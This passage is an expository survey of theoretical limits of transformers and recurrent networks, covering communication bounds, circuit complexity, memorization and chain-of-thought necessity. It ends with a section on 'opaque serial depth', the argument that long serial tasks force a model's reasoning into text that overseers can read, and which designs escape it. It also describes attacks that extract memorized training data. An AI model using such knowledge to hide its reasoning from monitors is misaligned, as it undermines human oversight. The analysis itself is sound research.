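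To solve Equality with few bits, Alice picks a random prime number of up to 40 bits, divides her string (read as one huge number) by it, and sends the prime and the remainder. Bob compares the remainder with his own. Two different strings rarely leave the same remainder. No such method exists for Index. Even if Bob may be wrong a fraction δ of the time, Alice must send at least (1 − *h*(δ))*n* bits, where *h*(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) is the *binary entropy*, the average uncertainty in a yes-or-no event of probability δ. But if Bob may speak first, he can send his position in 20 bits and Alice can answer with one.

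Trained networks always make some mistakes, so bounds that come from Index tell us more about them than bounds that come from Equality.

### From two people to a network

Researchers turn such a bound into a statement about networks in four steps.

1. Cut the input in two, and give one part to Alice and the other to Bob. Both have a full copy of the network's weights.
2. Each of them computes whatever the network computes from their own part alone.
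3. Where the network combines information from both parts, one sends the other the numbers required, at *p* bits per number.
4. They end up with the network's output. If the network is always right, they have a correct protocol, so the bits they sent cannot be fewer than the communication bound.

Neither person has to send the weights, because both already know them. So a network with a trillion parameters can still fail if too few activations connect the two parts of its input.

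In a recurrent network, Alice runs the network over the first part of the input and sends the state to Bob, who runs it on the rest. Sending a state of *d* numbers at *p* bits each takes *dp* bits. If the task is to repeat a text, Bob's part is only the instruction to begin, so the state must distinguish every possible text. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits has room for about 3,900 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. This is the Myhill–Nerode argument with the classes counted in bits, and it also applies to lookup. When a question about an arbitrary text comes after the text, the task is Index, and the state must hold nearly all of the text. When the question comes first, the network only has to store the question, so the order of a prompt can make a large difference for a recurrent model.

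The same limit applies to several newer designs that save computation on long texts. One of these, *linear attention*, keeps a running sum instead of revisiting every earlier position. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes it a recurrent network with *H*(*d*² + *d*) numbers of state per layer, where *H* is the number of *attention heads* (separate attention computations that run side by side) and *d* is the length of the vector each head produces. With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the state is 798,720 bits per layer, or about 48,000 random tokens. A layer could retain a longer stretch of ordinary text, which is far more compressible.

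Transformers avoid this particular limit because they keep vectors for every position. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a task called sparse averaging, in which each position lists a few others and the model must output the average of their values at that position. The communication a transformer needs for this task grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while the communication a recurrent network needs grows as a power of the length.

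### One layer of attention and two facts

A prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. To give the birthday of Frédéric's father, a model has to apply one function (father of) and then another (birthday of) to the result. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably once the prompt contains enough such facts.

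Their proof uses three people. Grace knows a function *g*, Faye knows a function *f*, and each function assigns one of *n* values to each of *n* items. Xavier must find *f(g(x))*, and all three know *x*. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send as much as she likes, so she tells Xavier *g(x)*. But Faye never learns *g(x)*, so she doesn't know which value of *f* he needs. There are *nⁿ* possible functions *f*, and if she sends fewer than *n* log₂ *n* bits, two of these functions produce the same message. The two functions differ on some input, and if *g(x)* is that input, Xavier cannot tell which value is right. This is Index with a larger alphabet, where Alice's *n* entries each have *n* possible values instead of two.

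To connect this to a transformer, Faye writes the part of the prompt that lists *f*, Grace writes the part that lists *g*, and Xavier writes the question. The output of an attention head at the position of *x* is a weighted average, and each part of the prompt contributes separately to its numerator and denominator:

*y* = (*F* + *G* + *X*) / (*F′* + *G′* + *X′*)

Here *F* is the sum of Faye's vectors multiplied by their unnormalised weights, *F′* is the sum of those weights, and the other letters stand for Grace's and Xavier's shares. Faye can compute her share because it depends only on her own tokens and on *x*. She sends Xavier *d* numbers for *F* and one for *F′*, at *p* bits each, for each of *H* heads. He adds the shares, divides, and finishes the layer's computation himself. The whole exchange takes *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from Faye. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts if

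*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*.

If *R* is the gap between the two sides, the layer's error rate over random functions and questions is at least *R* / (3*n* log₂ *n*). Peng and colleagues also give a simple strategy for Faye, sending as many complete entries as will fit. Its error rate is about three times this lower bound, so the true minimum for the communication problem lies between the two.

A layer with *H* = 12, *d* = 64 and *p* = 16 has 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits available.

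| Entries in each list (*n*) | *n* log₂ *n* | Error rate at least | Error rate if Faye sends whole entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,966 | no bound | none |
| 2,000 | 21,932 | 14% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 30% | 91% |

For a layer with 12 heads of 64 numbers, the bound first applies at 1,218 entries. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has layers of this size, but it could read only 1,024 tokens, so a list that long would not fit. A layer with 64 heads of 128 numbers has 132,096 bits, and the bound applies to it from just under 10,000 entries. Many current models can read a list of that length.

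Peng and colleagues present the result as a possible root cause of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. This explanation is hard to accept for models with dozens of layers, because a second layer removes the obstacle. The first layer can fetch *g(x)*, and the second can then search for it in Faye's list. Writing *g(x)* first as part of a chain of thought also removes the obstacle. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not hold for several layers, and they offer only anecdotal evidence that models of the time failed on short lists.

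They also remark that *g* hardly matters in the proof. A layer faces the same limit if the prompt lists many people's birthplaces, ends by asking for Einstein's, and requires the answer at the last token, because the search from that token starts before the layer has brought Einstein's name there. One layer can't do a lookup that depends on the result of an earlier one. The two versions of Index, where Bob either speaks first or stays silent, differ in the same way. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to single layers of state-space models, a family of recurrent designs.

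### Coarser numbers and infinitely fine ones

The inequality has *p* on one side, so a designer can satisfy it for a harder task by increasing precision instead of width. This matters in practice because companies often *quantize* models, rounding their numbers to 8 or even 4 bits to make them cheaper to run. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that a single bit of precision can determine whether one layer can do a task. For every *p*, it constructs a version of Equality that a one-layer transformer can solve with *p* bits per number but not with *p* − 1.

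A small case shows where the threshold comes from. One head that outputs a single number sends two numbers across the cut, the numerator and the denominator. At *p* − 1 bits each, they carry 2*p* − 2 bits, one bit too few to compare strings of 2*p* − 1 bits. At *p* bits each, they carry enough, and the paper's transformer checks half of the string in the numerator and the other half in the denominator.

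Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why quantized models lose accuracy. They cite a drop from 84% to 80% on a set of language tests when the activations of BERT, an early transformer, were rounded to 8 bits. The connection is loose because BERT has many layers, the tests depend on meaning rather than exact identity, and Equality requires little communication once rare errors are acceptable. Their own experiment is better evidence. They trained single-layer transformers to compare strings, and accuracy fell as precision fell.

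Arguments that count bits don't work for a network whose numbers have unlimited precision. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, replaced the count of bits with the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no functions is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A family with few adjustable parameters and a short calculation has a small VC dimension, even if each parameter is an exact real number.

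In his proof, the prompt consists of a pointer to one position in a list, followed by the list, whose entries are all 1 or 2. The model must determine whether the entry at that position is a 1. He treats the pointer as the input and the list's contribution to the attention sums as the parameters. There are only *d* + 1 parameters, so if *d* and the network after the attention step are both small, the VC dimension is small too. But the list can contain any pattern of 1s and 2s, so a correct model must be able to label the *n* − 1 possible pointers in any way. Either *d* or the size of that network must therefore grow at least as some power of *n*. The theorem does not specify the power, so unlike the inequality of Peng and colleagues, it gives no numerical bound for a particular model.

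The limit now applies to the size of the network that follows the attention step, rather than to precision. Kozachinskiy points out that some limit is necessary, because attention could pack the entire input into one exact number and a large enough network could then unpack it and compute anything. The method also fails for Equality. To check whether a string is a palindrome, a layer can subtract each symbol in the second half from its mirror image in the first, multiply the differences by 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, and add them up. The sum is zero exactly when the string is a palindrome. A constant-size transformer can do this with exact numbers, but with few bits per number, checking for palindromes takes as large a transformer as Equality does.

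*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method. The *split VC dimension* of a function of several symbols is the largest VC dimension obtainable by treating some positions as inputs and the rest as parameters. One example is the function (*x₁* and *x₂*) xor (*x₃* and *x₄*), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. With *x₁* and *x₃* as the inputs, the answer is *x₂* when only *x₁* is 1, and *x₄* when only *x₃* is 1. Setting *x₂* and *x₄* can therefore label the input pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in all four ways, so the dimension is at least 2, and no other choice of inputs gives more.

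They proved that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least as a power of this dimension, and applied the theorem to function composition and to finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero modulo a given number. They also designed a form of attention that compares three tokens at a time instead of two. One small layer of this attention can solve these tasks, and in their experiments it learned them much better than standard attention did.

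### Why several layers are harder to bound

The simulation worked for one layer because Faye's share depended only on her own tokens and on *x*. By the second layer, each of her positions may already contain information from other parts of the prompt. Suppose every position can attend to every other, as in an *encoder* such as BERT. To simulate the second layer, Faye needs the first layer's output at each of her *n* positions, and each output requires another *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from the other people. Together, these bits are usually enough to send her the whole input, from which she could solve any task, so the argument gives no bound.

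Most current language models are *decoders*, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses this restriction to prove the first bound for several layers that does not depend on an unproved assumption.

Their task is a longer version of function composition. The prompt contains *L* tables, then a starting value, then a query with one part for each step after the first. The model looks up the starting value in a table, uses the result and a part of the query to choose an entry in the next table, and so on through all *L*. The tables appear in the reverse of the order the model needs, and each is much longer than the one after it. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, describe the task as essentially Index repeated many times, and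 extend the bound to a related task that quantum circuits of very small depth can solve.

In the proof, a different player holds each part of the prompt. At each layer, a player sends everything it knows to the holders of earlier parts, and each of them replies with 2*Hdp* bits for every token the sender holds. The holders of earlier parts then forget what they were told, because earlier positions in a decoder never receive information from later ones. The players with long tables don't know the query, so they cannot work out the answers in advance, and their tables are too long to send in full to the players with short ones.

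Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that the later players cannot tell apart many possible versions of the earlier tables. After *L* layers, the player who must answer has received the same messages for many versions of the final table. Some query asks for an entry where two of these versions differ. The player gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

By the theorem, an *L*-layer decoder fails whenever *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)), where *n* is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a decoder can solve the task with a width that grows only as a power of log *n*. An encoder needs only about log *L* layers, because all of its positions can attend to the query and it can combine the tables in pairs.

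These are strong statements about growth, but they don't apply at realistic sizes. For *Hdp* = 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288 and *L* = 2, the exponent is 1/256, and the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10¹⁰⁴⁷ tokens. Even with one layer, the minimum is about 10⁶⁵ tokens, whereas the inequality of Peng and colleagues applies from 1,218 entries.

Ye and colleagues extended the argument to hybrid models, which mix ordinary and linear attention to save computation. They proved that *L* − 1 layers of ordinary attention, each followed by as many as 2^(3*L*²) layers of linear attention, cannot solve the *L*-step task unless they are very wide. For *L* = 2, one ordinary layer and 4,096 linear layers cannot solve a task that three ordinary layers can. Linear layers add little because each passes only a fixed-size state along the prompt, however much information later positions need. The prompts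 must again be astronomically long for the result to apply.

No comparable theorem exists for encoders, and Chen and colleagues explain why by relating encoders to Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates joined by wires. An encoder of modest width can imitate any circuit of fixed depth whose gates respond only to how many of their inputs are 1. A good lower bound for 18-layer encoders would therefore also show that depth-3 circuits of this kind with slightly more than *n* wires cannot compute some function, and in 2024 nobody could prove that.

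In November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a linear number of steps. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound is *n* times a power of log *n*, the first of its kind to exceed linear growth. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked proof that connects the result to circuits of two-input gates. This does not yet give a bound for encoders, because a single attention layer written as a circuit already takes about *n*² wires, and a bound slightly above *n* does not show that a task is hard for an encoder.

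The argument can also handle several layers under stronger assumptions about the transformer. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies idealised transformers whose attention patterns follow the same rules at every input length. Suppose Alice holds the first half of an input of length 2*N* and Bob holds the second. Alice can send Bob about log *N* bits, up to a constant factor, which is enough for him to compute every activation in his half at every layer. The Equality bound therefore implies that no such transformer can check whether two halves of arbitrary length are identical.

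### How much, but not in what form

All of these arguments show that a certain amount of information must cross a cut, but they place almost no restriction on its format. If one network passes a list across the cut as a vector, another can pass a scrambled version and unscramble it on the other side. Both satisfy the same bound, even though a linear probe might read every entry from one and nothing from the other.

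The format of a message can affect whether decoding it is practical. In both Equality and Index, Alice's message determines her whole string, and the two messages can contain the same number of bits. With an Index message, anyone can recover the string by running Bob's procedure on each of the *n* positions. With an Equality message, the obvious method is to try candidate strings until Bob's procedure accepts one, which may take 2*ⁿ* attempts.

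The bounds also don't determine what the information means. The term *n* log₂ *n* is the logarithm of the number of possible lists, so it would be the same for birthplaces or random codes. Peng and colleagues note that if the list is predictable, its entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify it) replaces *n* log₂ *n*. If every mother in the prompt is a doctor, Faye needs to send almost nothing. So if a network does well on real data with too few bits for arbitrary lists, it must be using some regularity in the data, but the bound doesn't identify which.

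Above the threshold, the bounds no longer constrain the network. The layer with 12,480 bits has room for an entire list of 1,000 entries plus plenty of information that the network never uses. Just above the threshold, there is little spare room, so we can infer more about which information the network uses, as with the doorkeeper who could store only one bit.

### Training data that a learner must keep

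Communication bounds can also apply to training. Alice then holds the training data and sends Bob the trained model, which he uses to answer a new question. The model's weights are now the message, so they count toward its length. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) uses this set-up to prove that on some tasks every sufficiently accurate learner must store much of its training data, including details useless for prediction.

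One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. The population has *N* groups, each with its own random reference string of *d* bits. A training example contains the group's number, the first few bits of its reference string (cut off at a random point) and the next bit as the label. Noise flips each bit with probability δ/2. The learner receives *n* examples and must predict the next bit for new examples from the same groups. When *n* = *N*, about 37% of the groups appear exactly once, and Brown and colleagues call the examples from these groups *singletons*.

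If a test question concerns a group with a singleton, and the singleton is long enough to contain the tested position, its bit there is the best available prediction. Any position could be tested, so the learner must keep every bit, as Alice must in Index. With only one copy, it can't distinguish the bits that noise flipped from the correct ones, so it must keep the errors too.

Brown and colleagues measure memorization by the *conditional mutual information* *I(X; M | P)*. Imagine an observer who already knows every reference string and all the probabilities (together *P*) but has not seen the training data *X*. The quantity is the number of bits that this observer would learn about *X* from the model *M*. Since the observer already knows everything useful for prediction, what remains is information about the particular sample, such as which bits the noise flipped. For *n* = *N* and equally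 likely groups, with *s* ≈ 0.37 as the fraction of singletons, their theorem gives

*I(X; M | P)* ≥ *sn* · (*d* + 1)/2 · [*h*(δ/2) − *h*(2ε / (*s*(1 − δ)²))] − *n* log₂ *n*

where ε is how far the learner's error rate exceeds the best possible one. The factor (*d* + 1)/2 is the average length of an example including its label, and *h*(δ/2) is the amount of noise per bit.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups and 10,000 examples, the reference strings are 1,000 bits long, and noise flips one bit in ten. The training strings and labels contain about 5 million bits in total. A learner within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible error rate must store at least 600,000 bits about the noise in its sample. For a learner a full percentage point from the best, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing, so a learner that accepts slightly worse predictions might avoid memorizing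 the noise.

For this task, the stored data is also easy to extract. An accurate model given a group's number and no bits will predict the first bit of the singleton. Appending that bit and querying the model again gives the next one, and repeating this recovers the rest. Brown and colleagues ran attacks on a second task, in which a model must assign strings of bits to clusters. They trained simple classifiers on synthetic data and searched for inputs that the classifier assigned to a chosen cluster with high probability. Without access to the weights, these attacks recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an efficient attack exists for every learner, since a model could store its data in a form that is hard to read.

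*Differential privacy* guarantees that no single training example can noticeably change the finished model, which caps the mutual information. On these tasks, a learner with a strong enough privacy guarantee, or one that must compress its model too far, cannot match the accuracy of an unrestricted learner. The loss of accuracy falls on the examples most likely to be sensitive, which are unique records from small groups that a learner would otherwise memorize, along with their peculiar details. Some of this memorization turns out to have almost no benefit. A learner that has seen one example from a common group and one from an extremely rare group cannot tell which is which, so it must store both.

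It is uncertain how far this carries over to real language models. The proofs assume that groups are independent, but a real learner can often use what it knows about one kind of text to recognise a typing error in another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the results to hold without that assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also concludes that some problems with many yes-or-no features require memorization when the learner has only one relevant example.

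With somewhat more than *N* log *N* examples, nearly every group appears several times, so the learner can begin to separate signal from noise by comparing examples from the same group. For some of the tasks, a model exponentially smaller in *d* is then accurate enough. Collecting more records from a small group can therefore reduce how much a model has to retain about each member.

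## Problems with many steps: when a model must write out its reasoning

When each step of a task depends on the result of the one before, a transformer must either fit all the steps into one pass through its fixed number of layers or write out intermediate results as text. Many tasks that look sequential fit into one pass. Liu and colleagues showed that, for automata, a model can combine neighbouring steps in pairs and cover a long string in a few rounds. Proving that a model must write out its reasoning therefore requires proving that the task has no such shortcut, using tools from circuit complexity theory.

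### Circuits of fixed depth

A *Boolean circuit* computes a yes-or-no answer from *n* input bits using a loop-free network of simple gates. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the time the circuit takes, regardless of its size. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study how size and depth grow across a family of circuits, one for each *n*. In the three classes below, size may grow only as a polynomial in *n*, which rules out lookup tables.

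| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | constant |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | proportional to log *n* |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can count, so it can compute parity. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Every function in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can count *n* bits in a number of levels proportional to log *n*.

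William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose numbers have at most about log *n* bits, computes only functions in TC0. David Chiang later extended this to numbers with polynomially many bits (recounted in London and Kanade, 2025, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*). The bound holds because each layer multiplies, divides and exponentiates short numbers and adds up at most polynomially many of them. Majority circuits can do each of these operations in constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. The weights are constants in the circuit, so the result holds however the model is trained, and it relies on no unproved assumptions.

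If the number of bits is also fixed, the limit tightens from TC0 to AC0, and such a transformer cannot compute parity on strings of every length. The one-layer method of counting the 1s by attending equally to all positions fails because each position's weight of 1/*n* rounds to zero once the string is long enough.

### Shuffling five objects

For transformers with log *n* bits, we need a task outside TC0. The best-known candidate is to follow a series of shuffles of five objects and report the final arrangement, which is the task Li and colleagues gave their language models. In 1986, David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as anything in NC1 by showing how to write any NC1 computation as a series of such shuffles.

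To compute "A and B" for two input bits, we can use two shuffles, σ and τ. We apply σ if A is 1, apply τ if B is 1, undo σ if A is 1, and then undo τ if B is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel out and the objects end where they started. If both are 1, the objects generally end up somewhere else. For example, if σ moves five objects around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ moves them around 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four moves together send them around 1→3→2→5→4→1.

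This result is also a cycle through all five places, so it can serve as σ or τ in a larger formula. An extra shuffle handles NOT. Each level of nesting makes the series four times as long, but an NC1 circuit has only about log *n* levels, so the series has polynomial length. With three or four objects, the method fails after a few levels because the nested moves always cancel. A fixed number of layers is enough to follow shuffles of so few objects.

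A fixed-depth transformer that could follow shuffles of five objects at every length could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. No such transformer exists if the two classes differ, but whether they differ appears to be still open. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open in August 2026. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) describe even a weaker statement as a big open problem: that TC0 does not contain all of NEXP, a class that includes problems thought to take exponential time. The theory titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* include no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

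Known lower bounds are slightly too weak to separate the classes. A majority circuit of depth *d* needs about *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*d*)) wires to compute parity, with *c* ≈ 2.41. According to *TC0 wires*, proving a bound of this form for every *c* above 1, for a task as hard as shuffling, would separate them. At depth 10, the known bound is *n*^1.00015, while a bound with *c* = 1.1 would be *n*^1.39.

Even if the classes differ, the theorem rules out only a single network that works at *every* length. A model that combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs needs about 20 rounds for a million shuffles, and many current models have more than 20 layers. Shuffling is the clearest case in theory, but a large model does not have to write out any steps for it on texts of realistic length.

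### What writing, padding and looping add

Written steps remove the limit, because a model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle only has to look up one combination at a time. More generally, with polynomially many written tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They solve these problems by writing out the computer's work step by step.

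It matters that the model chooses these tokens itself. *Padding* adds blank tokens, such as a row of dots, which give the model more positions to compute at but no way to return a result from the top layer to the bottom. In London and Kanade's construction, the blank positions stand for the gates and wires of a circuit, and every two layers of the transformer carry out one layer of the circuit. With enough padding, transformers of fixed precision can compute everything in AC0, and those with log *n* bits can compute everything in TC0. Without padding, the fixed-precision models compute strictly less than AC0. London and Kanade also proved unconditionally that for any fixed depth there is a larger fixed depth at which padded, fixed-precision transformers can compute more, so padding cannot fully replace layers.

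Padding may still help in practice. In experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them, although parity is well within TC0.

*Looping* runs the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a padded transformer solves exactly the problems in TC*ᵈ* when its number of loops grows as (log *n*)*ᵈ*, where *n* is the input length. TC*ᵈ* is the class of majority circuits with that depth. The proof assumes idealised attention that averages over the best-matching positions. With *d* = 1, the solvable problems include tracking shuffles of five objects and deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Allowing any power of log *n* gives the class NC, the problems that parallel machines can solve very fast.

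Complexity theorists expect some problems in P to lie outside NC. One candidate is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. If NC ≠ P, no general method shortens the work on such problems as drastically as pairing shortens shuffling. These problems would then make a stronger case for written reasoning than shuffling does, but nobody has proved that NC ≠ P.

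Looping and writing both add serial steps, but a looped model passes its intermediate results along as vectors, while a model that writes must put them into tokens.

### How many written steps

One argument gives lower bounds on how many tokens a model must write before it answers. Suppose the model writes *S* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, so there are *Vˢ* possible texts. We can build a circuit with a separate branch for each text. Each branch checks that the model would have written each token after the ones before it, then reads off the answer. All the checks run in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant, but its size grows with *Vˢ*.

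If *S* is a constant times log *n*, then *Vˢ* is a polynomial in *n* and the circuit is still in TC0. A transformer that writes a logarithmic number of tokens therefore stays within TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, it needs more than a logarithmic number of tokens to follow shuffles of five objects at every length.

For transformers of fixed precision, similar reasoning gives an unconditional bound. Johan Håstad proved that a circuit of depth *d* made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 2^(*k n*^(1/(*d* − 1))) gates to compute the parity of *n* bits, where *k* depends only on *d*. So *Vˢ* must be about that large, and *S* must grow at least as a power of *n*. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) uses Håstad's theorem to prove such a bound for a task in which the model reads a string of bits, then a pointer to one of them, and must say whether that bit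 differs from the parity of the whole string. Steifer compares the task to asking an agent to list all the events in a log that occurred while a user was logged in.

Steifer proved that the task separates three kinds of model.

- A model with only attention layers needs a number of written tokens that grows as a power of the input's length.
- A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent design, needs at least *n* − 1 bits of state, however much it writes. It has to store the string before it sees the pointer, as in the Index problem.
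- A hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no written tokens at all. The recurrent layer tracks parity and the attention layers fetch the bit.

So whether a task forces a model to write out its reasoning depends on the architecture as well as the task. Hybrids of this kind are already in use. For example, Qwen3-Next, an open language model, mixes the two designs across its 48 layers.

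The bound for attention is of little use for studying any particular model, because its exponent shrinks as the circuit gets deeper. The circuit's depth is at least the number of layers and usually several times larger. At a circuit depth of 100 and an input of a million bits, *n*^(1/99) is about 1.15. The theorem implies that the number of tokens must grow without limit as the input gets longer, but at realistic lengths it does not guarantee enough tokens for a short sentence.

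### Bounds on running time, and a premise that fell

Other results concern how long it takes to compute a transformer's output. Several depend on hypotheses about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. The strong version (SETH) allows *k* variables per condition and states that for every ε > 0 there is a *k* for which no algorithm takes only 2^((1 − ε)*n*) steps.

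In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as a polynomial times 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)), which is below 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c* once *n* is large enough. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent stays below *n* only beyond 65,536 variables.

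Josh Alman and Zhao Song had used SETH to show that computing attention over *N* tokens takes about *N*² steps, even when the vectors have only about log *N* numbers each. Their proof uses the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which asks whether two lists of *N* vectors of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same place. A satisfiability problem with *n* variables can be turned into this one by splitting the variables into two halves and listing all 2^(*n*/2) choices for each half. Each choice gets a vector with a 0 for every condition it satisfies and a 1 for every other condition. A pair with no 1 in the same place then satisfies all the conditions, so an algorithm much faster than *N*² for orthogonal vectors would contradict SETH. Attention compares every token with every other, so a fast way of computing it would also find orthogonal pairs quickly.

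Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended this to whole models in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*. They proved that a model with *L* layers of *H* heads takes about *LHN*² steps, assuming either SETH or a hypothesis about orthogonal triples. In their proof, each head searches for triples that include its own assigned vector, so saving work across heads would mean saving work across separate searches.

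These theorems remain valid as implications, but SETH no longer supports their conclusions, which may still be true. SETH implies the hypotheses about orthogonal vectors, but the reverse does not follow, so a faster algorithm for SAT does not by itself give a faster one for orthogonal vectors or for attention. Anyone who still believes that finding orthogonal pairs takes about *N*² steps has the same reason as before to believe that attention does too.

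Saha and colleagues also give a bound for models whose vectors are as long as the text. It assumes only that multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about *N*^ω steps with ω > 2. When they published it in March 2026, nobody knew whether ω was greater than 2. In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). The bound is therefore now unconditional, at about *LHN*^2.25 steps.

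| Claim | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers with log *n* bits stay within TC0 | none |
| Fixed-precision attention needs ever more written tokens for parity | none |
| Fixed-depth transformers cannot follow five-object shuffles at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Some tasks in P need more loops than any power of log *n* | NC ≠ P |
| Attention with short vectors takes about *N*² steps | hardness of orthogonal vectors (formerly SETH) |
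| Transformers with vectors as long as the text take about *LHN*^2.25 steps | none since November 2026 |

The claims about written reasoning don't assume ETH, but its refutation gives some reason for caution about the conjectures they do assume. Two other popular hypotheses were disproved in the same month. One held that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes about *n*² steps, but *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes *n*^1.9992. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes his notes from two years earlier on why he believed these hypotheses. Apart from his own opinion, his main reason was that many people had looked for better algorithms and failed. The case for TC0 ≠ NC1 is somewhat stronger because, by Barrington's theorem, a shortcut for one task would give a shortcut for everything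 in NC1. But it also rests partly on failed searches, and AI systems have recently succeeded in several such searches.

### Opaque serial depth

According to the alignment argument, if a task needs more serial steps than a network can do without writing, some intermediate results must pass through the text, where people or other programs overseeing the model can read them. Suppose a task takes at least a million operations in sequence and the model can do at most 10,000 between one written token and the next. The model must then split the operations into at least 100 stretches, with at least 99 written tokens between them. Applying this argument, unlike using a probe, requires no access to the model's activations.

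In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) gave a way to calculate the second of these numbers. They treat everything the model computes, including the tokens it feeds back to itself, as one circuit, and mark some points in it as interpretable. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that passes through no interpretable point, minimized over all circuits that compute the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. The limit on size again excludes lookup tables.

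Finding the best circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the circuit that the network's code describes. An operation on two numbers, such as an addition, counts as one step, and so does any reasonably smooth function of one number. A sum of *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because one can add them in pairs. For example, suppose a small network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply its activation function. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to apply the function. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add four numbers. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

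If the input and output tokens of Google's Gemma 3 models are marked as interpretable, the bounds at the longest permitted text are 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. A chain of unwritten steps can move from one position in the text to the next, but it must go up a layer each time, so it ends at the top layer. The team also released a program that calculates the bounds in seconds, with results about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

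Other designs behave very differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width and *T* the number of tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors for *C* steps | *C L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model that rereads and rewrites its own opaque memory | no limit |

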